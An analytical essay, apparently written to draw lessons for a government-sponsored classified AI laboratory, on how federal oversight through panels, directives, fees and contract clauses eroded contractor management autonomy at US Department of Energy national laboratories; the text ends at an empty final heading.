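# How contractors lost management autonomy at US Department of Energy national laboratories, and what it suggests for a classified AI laboratory

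## How is a contractor-run national laboratory meant to work?

The US Department of Energy owns 17 national laboratories. Their scientists design nuclear weapons, build particle accelerators and supercomputers, and do research on energy and on the cleanup of nuclear waste. Universities, companies and partnerships between them run 16 of the laboratories under contract, and federal employees run the other one. The laboratories had a combined budget of $14.3 billion in fiscal year 2014, $11.7 billion of it from the department, and employed more than 55,000 people (Glauthier, Cohon et al., 2015). The smallest, Ames, employed 280 people and the largest, Sandia, about 11,000.

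In 2014 Congress created the Commission to Review the Effectiveness of the National Energy Laboratories (from here on, the 2015 commission), which Glauthier and Cohon chaired. Its members described how the government had hired contractors because they could recruit, spend and manage more freely than an agency can, then supervised them so closely that much of this freedom disappeared. Anyone who wants a private organisation to run a classified AI laboratory for the government has reason to ask how that happened, starting with what the two sides agreed to.

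According to the 2015 commission, the government should decide the "what", meaning the strategic direction, and provide the money. The contractor and the laboratory it manages should decide "how" to do the science. The Department of Energy's contracting rules, *Part 970—DOE Management and Operating Contracts*, similarly require each contract to describe the work by its outcomes and final products, "as opposed to methods, processes, or design". For example, the department might decide that it wants a brighter x-ray source and fund it, and the laboratory would decide whom to hire and how to organise the project.

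### Ownership, contract and status

People who write about the laboratories, including government auditors, tend to conflate who owns the site, what kind of contract governs it, and what legal status the research body has.

The government owns the site and an outside organisation operates it, an arrangement officials call government-owned, contractor-operated. That phrase does not specify the terms on which the operator works.

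An outside organisation runs a national laboratory under a management and operating contract, which covers a whole government site rather than a single project. The site can also be a testing facility or a plant for special production. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 formalised this type of contract, and the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government-wide rulebook for purchasing, long covered it in subpart 17.6. Only the Department of Energy and other agencies with statutory authority may use such contracts, and the Secretary of Energy must authorise each use. Some functions stay with the government under any such contract. Under the current wording, in Part 17 of *FAR Overhaul*, a contractor may not direct federal staff (except in training), regulate in the government's name or determine basic government policy.

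The department recognises such contracts partly by the "special, close relationship" that the government must keep with the contractor and its personnel. The 2015 commission cited this phrase when it explained what makes these contracts unusual. The FAR Council, which writes the Federal Acquisition Regulation, has dropped the identifying criteria from its own text, as ExecutiveGov reported, but they remain in the Department of Energy's *Part 917—Special Contracting Methods* (2026). After the phrase, the rule lists safety, security, cost control and site conditions as examples, all subjects on which an overseer is likely to want a say.

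Federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a status given to a research body rather than to a contract. Under rules long found at FAR 35.017, and now in Part 35 of *FAR Overhaul*, an agency may sponsor such a center to meet a long-term research need that neither its own staff nor ordinary contractors could meet as well. The center gets unusual access to government employees, facilities and data, including other suppliers' confidential data. In return it must act in the public interest with objectivity and independence, stay free of organisational conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. It may not use its access to compete with private firms. A sponsoring agreement lasts at most five years, and the agency must review its need for the center before renewing. The Department of Energy sponsored only 16 of the 42 centers that existed in 2021, according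 to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2021).

The FAR Council's rewrite renumbered these rules, putting management and operating contracts in subpart 17.7 and research centers in subpart 35.4. GSA, the General Services Administration, describes the research-center rules as retained in plainer language. Agencies apply the new text as a deviation from the old regulation until formal rulemaking is complete. The four proposals that the SBA Office of Advocacy listed for comment by July 2026 dealt with other parts of the regulation.

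At the energy laboratories, the government owns the site and an outside body holds the contract. The Congressional Research Service describes FFRDCs as owned by the federal government, while GAO's *Federal Research* (2008), a report by Congress's auditors, describes them as privately owned. Neither description fits all FFRDCs. The current FAR rules on FFRDC status do not prescribe an owner, and they leave the question of who gets the assets if the relationship ends to the sponsoring agreement.

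The status adds little to the contract. When the department withdrew it from two naval-reactor laboratories, Bettis and Knolls, in 1992, the change made no difference to their existence, contracts, mission or work assignments, according to the Department of Energy Inspector General's *Inspection of the Policies and Procedures for the Designation and Continuation* (1993). Department officials had never wanted the status. In the early 1980s they called a single government-wide policy for such centers "wholly inappropriate", and the National Science Foundation told them that a place on the official list would bring only a perception of prestige. Procurement officials listed 20 of the department's laboratories anyway in 1984, and the department replied that it would keep using its existing contract procedures.

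The laboratories operated for decades before any government-wide policy set out the FFRDC model. Any autonomy they had in the early years came from their contracts and from the habits of the officials who administered them. This complicates the 2015 commission's call for a return to "the spirit of the FFRDC model".

### Freedoms, costs and risks

According to the 2015 commission, the arrangement should let a laboratory compete for scientists who would not take a job on federal terms, because its staff work for the contractor and civil-service rules do not apply to them. The laboratory should also be able to move resources to new problems as needs change, and to use the scientific and management practices of its parent organisation, meaning the university, company or consortium that holds the contract. Laboratories have always had the least freedom over money, because the sponsoring agency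 and Congress control the budget.

Under a management and operating contract, the government typically reimburses the contractor's allowable costs and adds a fee. Many contractors are companies that their parents created for a single contract, so they may own almost nothing. In that case, the Department of Energy counts the parents' resources only if the parents have legally committed, normally through a performance guarantee, to supply what the contractor needs and to take over its obligations. The contractor's main risks are losing its fee, damaging its reputation and having to cover costs that the department refuses to reimburse. The department can cut the fee if an employee breaks the rules on classified information.

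A buyer who reimburses a seller's costs also pays for the seller's mistakes, so it has a constant reason to supervise the work, whereas a buyer who pays a fixed price for a finished product has little reason to do so. The Department of Energy relied particularly on the budget to control costs. According to its Inspector General, the department decided in 1985 that its management and operating contractors need not submit certified cost data when they won or extended a contract, reasoning that it controlled costs through the budget. Officials who depend on the budget in this way will be slow to relax their control over it.

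The rules also never made the contractor's discretion a right. *FAR Overhaul* requires contracting officers to ensure that each contract gives the government "broad and continuing rights" to involve itself in technical and managerial decisions when necessary. Under the Department of Energy's rules, federal officials must authorise work before it begins and before the contractor incurs any cost. The department's internal orders and manuals, known as directives, bind a laboratory once a contracting officer adds them to the contract. Officials could therefore require more and more approvals for years without breaching the rules or the contract, though the contractor might fairly complain that they had abandoned the spirit of the arrangement.

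The 2015 commission called the contractor's freedom perhaps the greatest strength of the model, and added that contractors must continually earn it by delivering results and building trust. This is a sensible way to run a partnership, but it means the contractor decides how to work only as long as the department is willing to let it.

### The first contractors

The arrangement dates from the Second World War. In 1943 the army hired the University of California to run a laboratory at Los Alamos to design an atomic bomb, with the government covering the costs. Many people believed then that the government's inflexibility made it hard to recruit and keep technical talent, and the Congressional Research Service notes that many still do. After the war, officials wanted to keep the academic scientists. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 turned the improvised wartime arrangement into a regular form of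 contract under the new Atomic Energy Commission, a forerunner of the Department of Energy.

At President Truman's request, AT&T took over the weapons-engineering laboratory at Sandia in 1949 through its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, and ran it without profit until 1993. The company supplied managers and industrial methods as a public service, while the government paid the costs and bore much of the risk. AT&T did insist on protection, and from 1964 it held a presidential exemption under which the government's promise to indemnify it applied whether or not Congress had appropriated the money, according to the Department of Energy Inspector General.

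In 1993, the Department of Energy Inspector General found that the same contractors had run ten of the department's 19 research centers for more than 40 years. When the contracts had last come up for renewal, the department had extended 18 of the 19 without competition. It put the other out to bid because the contractor, in place since 1952, wanted to leave.

Long tenure can support the division between "what" and "how". An operator that expects to stay for decades has time to learn what its sponsor needs and a reputation to protect. But it also has little to fear from one bad year, and by 1993 the government was more concerned about this drawback than about the benefits. The inspectors found no procedures to ensure that the centers ran cost-effectively, and that May the Secretary of Energy told a House subcommittee that the department was not adequately in control of its contractors. Today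 the Department of Energy's stated policy is full and open competition for these contracts, and the Secretary must approve any extension without competition.

### Who sits above a laboratory

Argonne, a science laboratory near Chicago, illustrates the chain of command. Congress appropriates the money, can attach conditions to it, and orders audits and studies. Department headquarters sets policy. Each laboratory has a stewarding office within headquarters that is responsible for it. The Office of Science stewards Argonne and nine other laboratories. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency inside the department, oversees the weapons laboratories Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. Four smaller program offices steward one laboratory each.

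The office that stewards a laboratory is seldom its only funder. Argonne's battery researchers, for example, combine basic science money from the Office of Science with money for applied work from the Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy. In fiscal year 2014, about a sixth of Argonne's budget came from outside the department.

Closer to the laboratory, a support center provides contracting and other administrative services to the department's offices. A site office, which NNSA calls a field office, houses the federal staff who manage the laboratory's contract and monitor its operations. Other federal offices inspect operations independently. UChicago Argonne, a subsidiary of the University of Chicago, holds the contract, and the laboratory director and the director's team work under that company.

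An advisory task force to the Secretary of Energy, whose report the 2015 commission quoted, counted six groups with a role in managing a laboratory: the director's team, the headquarters program offices, the site office, the service centers, the oversight offices and the contractor. Its members thought that having so many overseers made the operating environment highly burdensome. The number alone is weaker evidence of this than they implied, because any large company has auditors, lawyers and a finance department. The harm depends on how many of the six can hold up work on their own authority, and on whether anyone can overrule them.

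The parent organisation's role is the least settled in the chain. A laboratory answers only to the government, whereas its parent also answers to its own customers, partners and shareholders. The 2015 commission complained that the Department of Energy had written its contracts to secure good laboratory managers and had done little to involve the parents. Conflict-of-interest rules may be part of the reason. The department requires each contract to limit dealings between the people who run the laboratory and the parent company, including access to the site and the transfer of technical information out of it. Without these limits, a company could use privileged government information commercially. But the limits are hard to reconcile with the hope that the parent will bring in its own people and methods.

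### The laboratory that the government runs itself

Of the 17 laboratories, only the National Energy Technology Laboratory (NETL), which works on fossil fuels, is run by federal employees. In 2014 it had 1,380 of them and a budget of about $692 million. The 2015 commission judged that NETL's research had not consistently matched that of the best of the other laboratories. Only about 10 percent of NETL's funding supported its own research, while the rest went to outside bodies or paid for program management. The commission proposed that the department first separate the researchers from the administrators, and later consider turning the research part into a contractor-operated FFRDC.

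The commissioners gave three reasons for conversion. They thought contractor-operated laboratories had stronger ties to universities, were better at recruiting and keeping good people, and produced high-quality research more consistently. They acknowledged strong local opposition, including from elected officials and union representatives who feared for jobs, and asked for a careful study of the pros and cons before any decision.

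The comparison is a weak test of contractor management because it involves a single laboratory, which differs from the others in mission and structure as well as in who runs it. The commissioners observed that a director who must also oversee a large contracting operation has less attention for research, which would be true under any operator. Federal employees were running NETL throughout its collaboration with nearby universities, which the commissioners reported had brought significant gains in research quality and productivity, as measured by journal publications, until it ended in 2014.

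## What did the 2015 commission and earlier panels conclude?

Most of the evidence that federal control gradually reduced the contractors' autonomy comes from expert panels. The 2015 commission counted more than 50 studies of the national laboratories over the previous four decades and observed that an immediate concern, such as a security breach or a tight budget, had usually prompted them. The panels that dealt most directly with the contractors' autonomy reported between 1995 and 2015. They described much the same problems but proposed very different solutions.

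### A plan to take the laboratories out of government

Secretary of Energy Hazel O'Leary commissioned the most radical of these studies, as Yarris (1995) reported in *Galvin Task Force releases findings on DOE's national laboratories*. Robert Galvin, a former head of Motorola, chaired a task force of 23 people, most of them company executives and academic scientists, according to Physics Today. The task force spent ten months studying ten of the laboratories, which together cost about $6 billion a year.

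The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's *Alternative Futures for the Department of Energy National Laboratories* (1995), usually known as the Galvin report, concluded that contractors nominally ran the laboratories, but the department now controlled so much that the arrangement had become a "virtual GOGO", meaning government-owned and government-operated. The report described this as the natural course of any such arrangement, because an owner wants to take charge and able officials want to add value, which in practice means adding supervision. That supervision makes work for more officials, who also need managing. According to the report, Congress had driven much of this by prescribing in detail how the department should run things. The report also criticised the laboratories as too large for their missions, too eager to find new ones, and behind the best business practice in their own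 management.

Earlier panels had recommended adjustments to the system, with little result, so Galvin's group proposed replacing it. Congress would create one or more not-for-profit corporations to run the laboratories. The President would appoint the trustees, who would choose the managers. Congress would provide money for several years at a time in a few broad blocks, and the department would buy research as a customer, without telling the laboratories how to do it. The department's field offices might no longer have a role.

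The commercial analogy is the weak part of this plan. Galvin's group wrote that a good commercial customer simply buys a result for a given price. But nobody can fix a price in advance for most of what these laboratories do, so the department would still have a reason to supervise them. In one version of the plan, the department would also have kept allocating money to specific projects, which is an easy way to rebuild detailed control. The group warned against "creeping micromanagement" under the new system but didn't say what would stop it.

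Their estimate of the savings deserves little weight. They asked people who worked at the laboratories how much the change would save, heard answers from 10 to 50 percent, and then forecast a 20 to 50 percent improvement in effectiveness. Those people stood to gain from lighter supervision, and nobody seems to have checked their guesses against financial accounts.

The members also disagreed about whether the plan should include the weapons laboratories, which do the most secret work, because designing nuclear weapons needs strict controls. An appendix listed more modest changes in case Congress insisted on keeping the existing arrangement, such as judging laboratories by results, ending approvals of individual transactions and cutting duplicate audits. Later panels mostly recommended changes of this kind.

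GAO, Congress's auditor, saw the problem differently. A month later, its testimony *Department of Energy* (1995) described laboratories that lacked clear missions and coordinated poorly, so that the department underused their talents. Galvin's group also wanted clearer missions, but an official who accepted GAO's diagnosis might well conclude that the laboratories needed more central direction.

### Repairs within the department

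Seventeen years passed before another panel reviewed nearly the whole system. Congressional appropriators asked the National Academy of Public Administration, an independent body with a congressional charter, to review the department's oversight of its 16 contractor-operated laboratories. Two opposing complaints prompted the request. Committee staff thought some contractors had collected almost their entire fee on major projects without delivering what they had promised. The laboratory directors had sent the Secretary a list of 20 policies and practices they considered burdensome and unnecessary.

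A six-member panel of the National Academy of Public Administration gave a much milder diagnosis than Galvin's in *Positioning DOE's Labs for the Future* (2013). It found that, for the most part, the laboratories did important work successfully and the department's evaluations measured the right things. Its main concern was that nobody in the department planned for the laboratories as a whole. The panel relied mainly on interviews at department headquarters, nine laboratories and their site offices. Its staff also compared the department's practice with that of six FFRDCs sponsored by other agencies.

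The directors' list of 20 complaints shows how hard it is to tell whether things have improved. By January 2013 the department and the directors counted all but one as resolved, but some laboratory officials told the Academy's staff that "resolving" a complaint had sometimes meant deciding to do nothing about it.

The Academy panel wanted to keep the existing stewarding offices. It supported the department's shift from checking individual transactions to checking whether each laboratory's own controls worked, but urged caution because those controls were more mature at some laboratories than at others. It proposed replacing the yearly award fee with a small fixed fee. It also wanted Congress to set up a two-year outside commission to study the laboratories' long-term future.

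### Who should own the weapons laboratories?

Several other panels examined only NNSA and its three laboratories. Congress had created NNSA after management concerns, security scandals and allegations of espionage in the late 1990s, hoping that a separately organised body within the department would do better.

Congress later asked a panel led by Norman Augustine and Richard Mies, a retired admiral, to examine how the nuclear weapons enterprise was performing and to consider alternatives (Augustine and Mies, 2014, *Interim Report of the Congressional Advisory Panel on the Governance of the Nuclear Security Enterprise*). The panel concluded that the 1999 reform had failed. Its final report, also published in 2014, named five problems, which the 2015 commission summarised in its own *Interim Report* (2015): fading attention from national leaders, poor implementation of the law that set up NNSA,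 a lack of proven management practices, dysfunctional relations with the contractors, and too little collaboration with the Department of Defense.

Only one of these five disorders directly concerns the contractors' autonomy. Mies (2016) told Congress that the root cause was the loss of focus on the nuclear mission since the end of the Cold War, which had made nuclear weapons "orphans" in both the executive and legislative branches. On this account, officials resort to detailed control partly because nobody senior is setting priorities, and giving contractors more freedom would not by itself fix that lack of leadership.

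The panel wanted the President to guide the enterprise more directly. It also wanted NNSA moved back under the department (Jacobson 2014, *Governance Panel Calls for NNSA Move Back Under DOE*). Members of Congress were still considering the idea in February 2016 (Tabirian 2016, *Lawmakers Revisit Advisory Panel Recommendation to Integrate NNSA Into DOE*). Augustine (2016) stressed that the panel had been unanimous.

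A committee of the National Research Council, the study arm of the National Academies, had already studied how the same laboratories managed science and engineering. The 2015 commission cited that study, which it dated to 2012, among those that favored giving the laboratories more say over priorities. It also cited the study for the complaint that unclear roles and conflicting orders made people focus on compliance instead of managing risk.

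Congress then asked for an assessment of whether the departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies should jointly sponsor the weapons laboratories. A second Research Council committee, chaired by Richard Meserve, advised against this in 2015. The other agencies showed no sign of wanting to become sponsors, and none reported trouble getting work done at the laboratories, though they found them expensive. But the committee found that redundant approvals slowed work for other agencies. It proposed standing agreements on the scope of such work, so that a new project within that scope would need only a discussion of funding.

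Meserve's committee also wanted to strengthen an existing council of the four parties, which would assess the laboratories' performance and help plan their investments. A task force of the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board agreed about joint sponsorship but objected strongly to the plan for the council. In *SEAB Task Force comments on Aligning the Governance Structure of the NNSA* (2015), it argued that a council with such powers would contradict the committee's own conclusion that the Department of Energy should remain the sole owner. The task force expected agencies that judged one another's investment needs to produce contradictory priorities and unaffordable demands. It preferred a single headquarters office within NNSA to look after the health of NNSA's laboratories.

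The same task force produced a general report on the laboratories, which the advisory board approved in June 2015. The Secretary had asked the task force to pick a few issues on which he could act himself, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Assessment and Response to Recommendations* (2016). This excluded anything as drastic as Galvin's corporation, which would have needed action by Congress. The members described laboratories "choking" on duplicative requirements, according to ExchangeMonitor's *SEAB Task Force* (2015). An April draft, the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's *Report of the Secretary of Energy Task Force on DOE National Laboratories* (2015), gave top priority to settling who has authority over what and adopting a disciplined process for carrying out change. It also proposed testing new management practices in limited experiments.

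These structural remedies conflict. Galvin's group wanted to distance the laboratories from the department, whereas Augustine and Mies wanted to bring the agency that oversees three of them closer to the Secretary. Soon after the Galvin report, *Fixing the National Laboratory System*, an article in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, criticized a "mountain of incompatible recommendations". The panels agreed far more about smaller changes. For instance, the Academy panel, the Augustine-Mies panel and the 2015 commission all wanted a fixed fee, and the Secretary's task force supported it.

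### The 2015 commission and "broken trust"

Congress ordered another review in January 2014, covering all 17 laboratories. The 2015 commission's interim report says the Galvin and Academy panels also covered all the laboratories, but the Galvin panel studied ten and the Academy panel left out the one that federal employees run.

Congress asked the commission whether the laboratories matched the department's priorities, duplicated one another and were the right size. It also asked about the effect of federal oversight, overhead costs, and the use of the discretionary research money that laboratory directors control. It wanted the commission to compare the laboratories' governance with industrial and academic benchmarks, and to consider the cost and effectiveness of using universities or other research centers instead.

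Glauthier and Cohon led seven other members: Norman Augustine, Wanda Austin, Charles Elachi, Paul Fleury, Susan Hockfield, Richard Meserve and Cherry Murray. The original deadline was February 2015. Because the task was so large, Secretary of Energy Ernest Moniz and Senator Dianne Feinstein agreed to split it into two phases. The first covered the laboratories' missions and planning, and the second covered their operation and oversight.

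The commissioners visited five laboratories in the first phase and the other 12 in the second. On the early visits they toured facilities, met each laboratory's leaders and federal site office, and had lunch with young scientists. Their research staff interviewed more than 160 people in the first phase alone. Over the whole study, the commission drew on staff at more than 100 offices in government and elsewhere, and heard 85 witnesses at public meetings. The final report, with 36 recommendations, was unanimous.

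The commission's central finding was that many of the problems described in earlier reports stemmed from "broken trust" between the department and its laboratories. The commissioners described a cycle in which laboratories that do not trust the department keep quiet about their dealings with Congress and other agencies, report problems late, and start new programs without drawing attention to them. The department notices that it is missing information and responds with more milestones, budget limits and approvals, which give the laboratories further reason to withhold information. Congress had also lost trust after several conspicuous failures of security, safety and project management, and had tightened its own controls on the department's money.

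This diagnosis changed somewhat during the study. In February 2015 the commissioners attributed the excessive control to apparently high risk aversion in the department. By October they said both sides were at fault. The later account seems better because it explains why sensible officials might behave this way, but it doesn't explain how the relationship first went wrong. The commissioners had admitted in their interim report that the root causes were hard to identify, and that this was one reason earlier recommendations had been so difficult to carry out.

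The commissioners' main remedy kept the existing structure. Each year, the department and each laboratory would agree on an operating plan of fewer than ten pages, and the department would then leave the laboratory free to carry it out. If a laboratory failed, the department would tighten control over that laboratory but not the others. The commissioners also wanted a standing body to track whether anyone acted on their recommendations, because nobody had tracked this after earlier reports.

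In the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's *Task Force comments on the Final Report of the Commission to Review* (2016), the task force endorsed these conclusions a little wearily, calling the work a thorough recitation of "a well-told story". The commission had in effect concluded that the laboratory system was about right and that excessive regulation was the problem. The task force thought this would have been more convincing if the commissioners had compared the existing system with quite different ways of organising the laboratories.

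### Where relations were worst

The commissioners found that relations with overseers were best at the Office of Science laboratories and worst at the three weapons laboratories. Two Office of Science laboratories, Pacific Northwest and Brookhaven, had much better relations with their site offices and with headquarters in 2015 than ten years earlier. The commissioners found burdensome or duplicative inspections at almost every laboratory, but most often at the weapons laboratories. They also thought the design of the fee had damaged the weapons laboratories' relations with the government.

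The four applied laboratories, which work on energy technology and cleanup, are harder to place. The Office of Science sent all requests for data through one contact, who filtered them, while the offices overseeing the applied laboratories had no such filter. But the Office of Nuclear Energy had placed about half its staff in Idaho, where they talked with people at its laboratory every day. Putting the applied laboratories in the middle is reasonable, but there is little evidence for it, and one of the four has no contractor to supervise.

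The Office of Science may have better relations with its laboratories partly because of the work they do, and not only because it manages better. They mostly do basic research, while the weapons laboratories handle nuclear materials and secrets, and any overseer would watch those more closely. The Academy panel noted that the laboratories differ both in their missions and in how much safety and security risk their work carries. The change at Pacific Northwest and Brookhaven is more informative, because it compares each laboratory with its own past. The Office of Science kept its general mission over those ten years and relations still improved, so the people and their habits must matter to some extent. In their interim report, the commissioners likewise named the sponsoring office and the behavior of field office leaders and staff as the two main influences on how bad the problems became.

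### How much is the agreement worth?

The agreement among the fifty studies is weaker evidence than it would be if the panels had not shared members. Augustine co-chaired the panel on the weapons enterprise and then sat on the 2015 commission. Meserve chaired the Research Council committee, sat on the 2015 commission and belonged to the Secretary's advisory board, though not to its laboratory task force. Victoria Tschinkel served on both the Galvin task force and the Academy panel. Jonathan Breul and Allan Burman, both from the Academy panel, later joined the group that the National Academies assembled to track reform at NNSA.

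The commissioners acknowledged this overlap, and expert panels on a specialised subject will always draw on a small pool of people. The way they chose their topics is a bigger problem. They decided what to investigate in the second phase partly by how often each recommendation had appeared in earlier reports. This is a sensible way to find unresolved problems, but it also made the 2015 commission likely to repeat what earlier panels had said. On the confusion of roles within NNSA, the commissioners endorsed the Augustine-Mies panel's findings without investigating afresh.

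The panels also relied heavily on interviews. People under supervision usually know more about the burdens it puts on them than about the problems it prevents. The Academy's staff and the commissioners both interviewed federal overseers at length, as well as people at the laboratories. But the Galvin report gave about forty anecdotes of excessive oversight, and such anecdotes are weak evidence of how many rules are pointless.

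The panels lacked good data on the cost of federal control. The Academy panel stated that it had not studied costs. The 2015 commission collected lists of inspections from the laboratories, but a count of inspections does not measure the hours they took or the accidents they prevented. The commission also compared overhead rates, and the results count against the view that federal control is ruinously expensive. Rates at the science and applied laboratories were comparable to those that universities negotiate with the government. Rates at the weapons laboratories were higher, which the commissioners attributed to the special costs of nuclear and national security work. The comparison does not show that federal control was cheap, because universities also follow federal rules and overhead rates may not capture the time scientists lose. It does suggest that the largest savings Galvin's group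 heard about were unrealistic.

The commissioners also judged the laboratories' research to be of high quality and mostly well matched to the department's needs, and did not consider them inefficient overall. If so, the harm consists mainly of work the laboratories might have done with more freedom, which nobody can observe directly.

For these reasons the 50 studies are probably worth about three or four independent ones, which is still a fair amount of evidence. Most of Galvin's group had no long association with the department or its laboratories, and the group reached its view of the problem 20 years before the 2015 commission did. The Academy panel started from a complaint that contractors had got away with too much, yet it supported less checking of individual transactions. They are unlikely to have all imagined the control they described. There is much less reason to trust any panel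 on how much that control cost, or on which new structure would have prevented it.

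## How do rules and approvals reach into a laboratory's daily work?

The 2015 commission came closer than any other panel to estimating what federal control costs. In its technical volume, Glauthier and colleagues traced how the department writes a rule, how the rule enters a laboratory's contract and what the laboratory then has to do. Fire protection is a good example because the laboratory that had to comply calculated its costs.

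### From a draft to the laboratory floor

The department's fire-protection rules are part of Order 420.1, which covers facility safety. Orders are the main kind of directive. A headquarters office drafts an order and takes it to the Directives Review Board. In 2015 the board's voting members came from the under secretaries' offices, the general counsel's office and the office responsible for health, safety and security. The laboratory directors and the site offices each had one nonvoting representative. Under the Department of Energy's *Departmental Directives Program* (2024), the laboratory directors' council still has only an advisory seat.

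Anyone at a laboratory can comment on a draft order through a web application called RevCom. But the laboratory's designated contact may alter the comments to reconcile them, and the drafting office decides which to accept. The Deputy Secretary then approves the order. The process takes about 150 days.

After an order is approved, the federal contracting officer sends the laboratory the part that applies to contractors, and the laboratory's specialists work out what it would change. A standard contract clause, *Laws, regulations, and DOE directives* (2000), gives the contractor 30 days to report the likely effect on cost, performance and schedule. The contracting officer then decides, and may add the order to the contract without the contractor's consent. This last step can be quick. The department approved a new version of its order on *Scientific and Technical Information Management* (2026)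 on 5 August 2026, and the contract list published by Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago, shows it in effect on 18 August. The laboratory had presumably seen the text before its approval.

At the Thomas Jefferson laboratory in Virginia, which runs a particle accelerator, staff estimated that documenting and implementing the fire-protection standard would take two person-weeks and a $75,000 consultant. The laboratory also added a full-time employee to finish the documents and maintain the program. Because that salary recurs every year, the first estimate probably missed most of the cost. Some of the order's fire-protection requirements also duplicated the department's worker-safety regulation.

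Costs come up this late partly because nobody has to work them out sooner. The department's principles for directives call for an estimate of the financial impact only "if appropriate", and under the standard clause the contractor provides its figures once the department already intends to change the contract. The delay is understandable, because a laboratory can't estimate the cost of a rule until it knows the final wording and which of its buildings the rule covers. But by then the Deputy Secretary has approved the text, and the laboratory's objections go to a local contracting officer who did not write it. The office that wrote it has little reason to look for a cheaper version, because the cost comes largely out of the laboratory's overhead.

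Laboratories have some room to negotiate. At some sites a joint team of laboratory and federal specialists discusses each new requirement, and a board of leaders from both sides votes on any the team can't settle. A contract can also give a laboratory time to comply. The University of California's contract for Lawrence Berkeley added an order on packaging hazardous materials in March 2017 and gave the laboratory until April 2018 to implement it fully.

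A laboratory can also ask to follow an equivalent outside standard. Idaho, Pacific Northwest and Sandia used an international standard for environmental management in place of the department's order on sustainability. Most of the other laboratories that met the same standard had either never asked or failed to get approval. The commission heard two complaints about this process, and both may be right. Department staff said that contractors used it too little, and laboratory staff replied that officials' caution made it laborious.

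### How many rules, and how old

In 2015, 104 directives contained requirements for contractors: 87 orders, 12 manuals, four guides and a notice. The office for health, safety and security had written 31 of them and NNSA 25. The total had grown steadily since 1995, and faster after Congress set up NNSA, but the number of orders had hardly changed since 2010.

The Los Alamos contract contained 97 directives, while the contract for SLAC, an accelerator laboratory in California, contained 41. Glauthier and colleagues observed that laboratories with riskier work tended to have more directives, as one would hope. The relationship is loose, though, since Brookhaven, an Office of Science laboratory, had 85, the same number as Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory.

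Counting directives is a poor way to measure the burden, because one order may demand far more than another and officials can shorten the list by merging documents. In August 2026 the Department of Energy finished revising or cancelling about 58 directives, 34 of them in Lawrence Berkeley's contract, according to Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026). Fermilab's list shows more than 30 changes on a single day, including eight removals, yet it still contains 52 directives, compared with 51 in 2015. If the overhaul has reduced the burden at Fermilab, it must have done so by changing the directives' wording. The department's announcement, *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026), includes no estimate of the savings.

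The department's policy is to recertify each order every four years. In 2015, 60 of the 87 orders that bound contractors were overdue, and some had been awaiting recertification since 1992. The office that wrote an order was responsible for starting its review but could put it off indefinitely. The director of the Office of Management could cancel overdue orders but rarely did. The Office of Management had once considered letting directives expire automatically, but some officials worried about losing long-standing safety rules.

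Old rules can still be good ones. They are most clearly harmful when they require one edition of a standard that engineers keep improving. The department's worker-safety regulation, issued in 2006, required the 2005 edition of the National Electrical Code, and three newer editions had come out by 2015. Designers normally work to the latest edition, so a laboratory that did the same was technically in breach. The regulation also required the 2004 edition of a code for boilers and pressure vessels, which manufacturers no longer built to. Clearing the backlog of orders would not have fixed either problem, because both requirements were in a federal regulation, and a contractor cannot depart from a federal regulation without written relief from the regulator.

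Some people at the laboratories valued the department's safety rules, even where the rules differed from industry practice. Officials at Lawrence Berkeley told the commission that the University of California had chosen to apply some of these rules to construction on its own campus.

### Guidance that becomes an obligation

The department also publishes guides and technical standards, which describe acceptable ways to meet a requirement and are voluntary in principle. They become compulsory when an order invokes them, as orders for contractors did with 21 of the 173 technical standards active in 2015. Even when no order invokes a guide, federal overseers tend to treat it as the department's preferred method, so a contractor has to justify using another. The contract list at Fermilab still includes two guides, on risk management and performance baselines.

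In 2010 this confusion led to a dispute within the government. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body that oversees safety at nuclear weapons sites, found that NNSA's laboratories had departed from the methods in a technical standard on nuclear safety. It recommended a plan to bring possible radiation exposures within the standard. The department replied that the standard "was not written as a prescriptive item-by-item requirements document" and that several layers of protection covered the few facilities that might exceed its threshold. Glauthier and colleagues presented this as a success for sensible risk judgment. But the contracts invoked the standard and a federal regulation referred to it, so the board had grounds for its reading. A contractor has less reason than the department to contest such a reading, because the department also grades the contractor's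 performance.

Nuclear rules can spread to ordinary work in a similar way. The department's requirements allow a "graded approach", in which controls should match the hazard, but this depends on someone at the site office or the laboratory being willing to take responsibility for applying less than the strictest version. An official who would be blamed for an accident but gets no credit for saving time will tend to be strict everywhere.

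The evidence that this happens often is thin. The commissioners reported it mainly as a worry of laboratories with both kinds of facility, and noted that some were consolidating their nuclear work to run more efficiently. Their figures on buildings and other structures are inconclusive. At Livermore 26 percent of these were nuclear or radiological, and at Sandia only 1 percent, yet the two contracts had almost the same number of directives. At SLAC the share was 17 percent, and its contract had half as many. These categories include both seriously dangerous plants and rooms that hold a little radioactive material, and weapons work brings its own rules. Still, the share of nuclear or radiological structures clearly does not determine how many directives a laboratory gets.

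### What a contract change costs

Sandia kept the best record of the work that contract changes create. Between January and June 2015, NNSA asked it to accept two purchasing clauses in place of the department's main directive on human resources, and to add or modify 55 other clauses and 14 directives. The human resources change alone took about 20 hours of contract administration and 130 hours from the staff who handled labor relations, hiring, pay, benefits and pensions. The two sides eventually agreed on another solution and left out the two purchasing clauses.

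A hundred and fifty hours is about a month of one person's time. Even if each of the roughly 70 changes had taken that long, which is unlikely, reviewing them would have occupied about a dozen of the laboratory's roughly 11,000 employees for the six months. On this scale, reviewing rules is an irritation rather than a serious drain. Any serious damage from the rules must come from complying with them or waiting for permission.

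Livermore estimated that reviewing and negotiating an average contract modification took about 35 full-time-equivalent employees, which is hard to believe. If that means 35 people for a year, it is several hundred times what Sandia spent on its human resources clauses. The commissioners printed the two figures side by side without explaining the difference.

Some of the clauses are silly. One, from the government-wide purchasing rules, required vending machines to accept and dispense $1 coins, with signs telling customers so.

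### Waiting for permission

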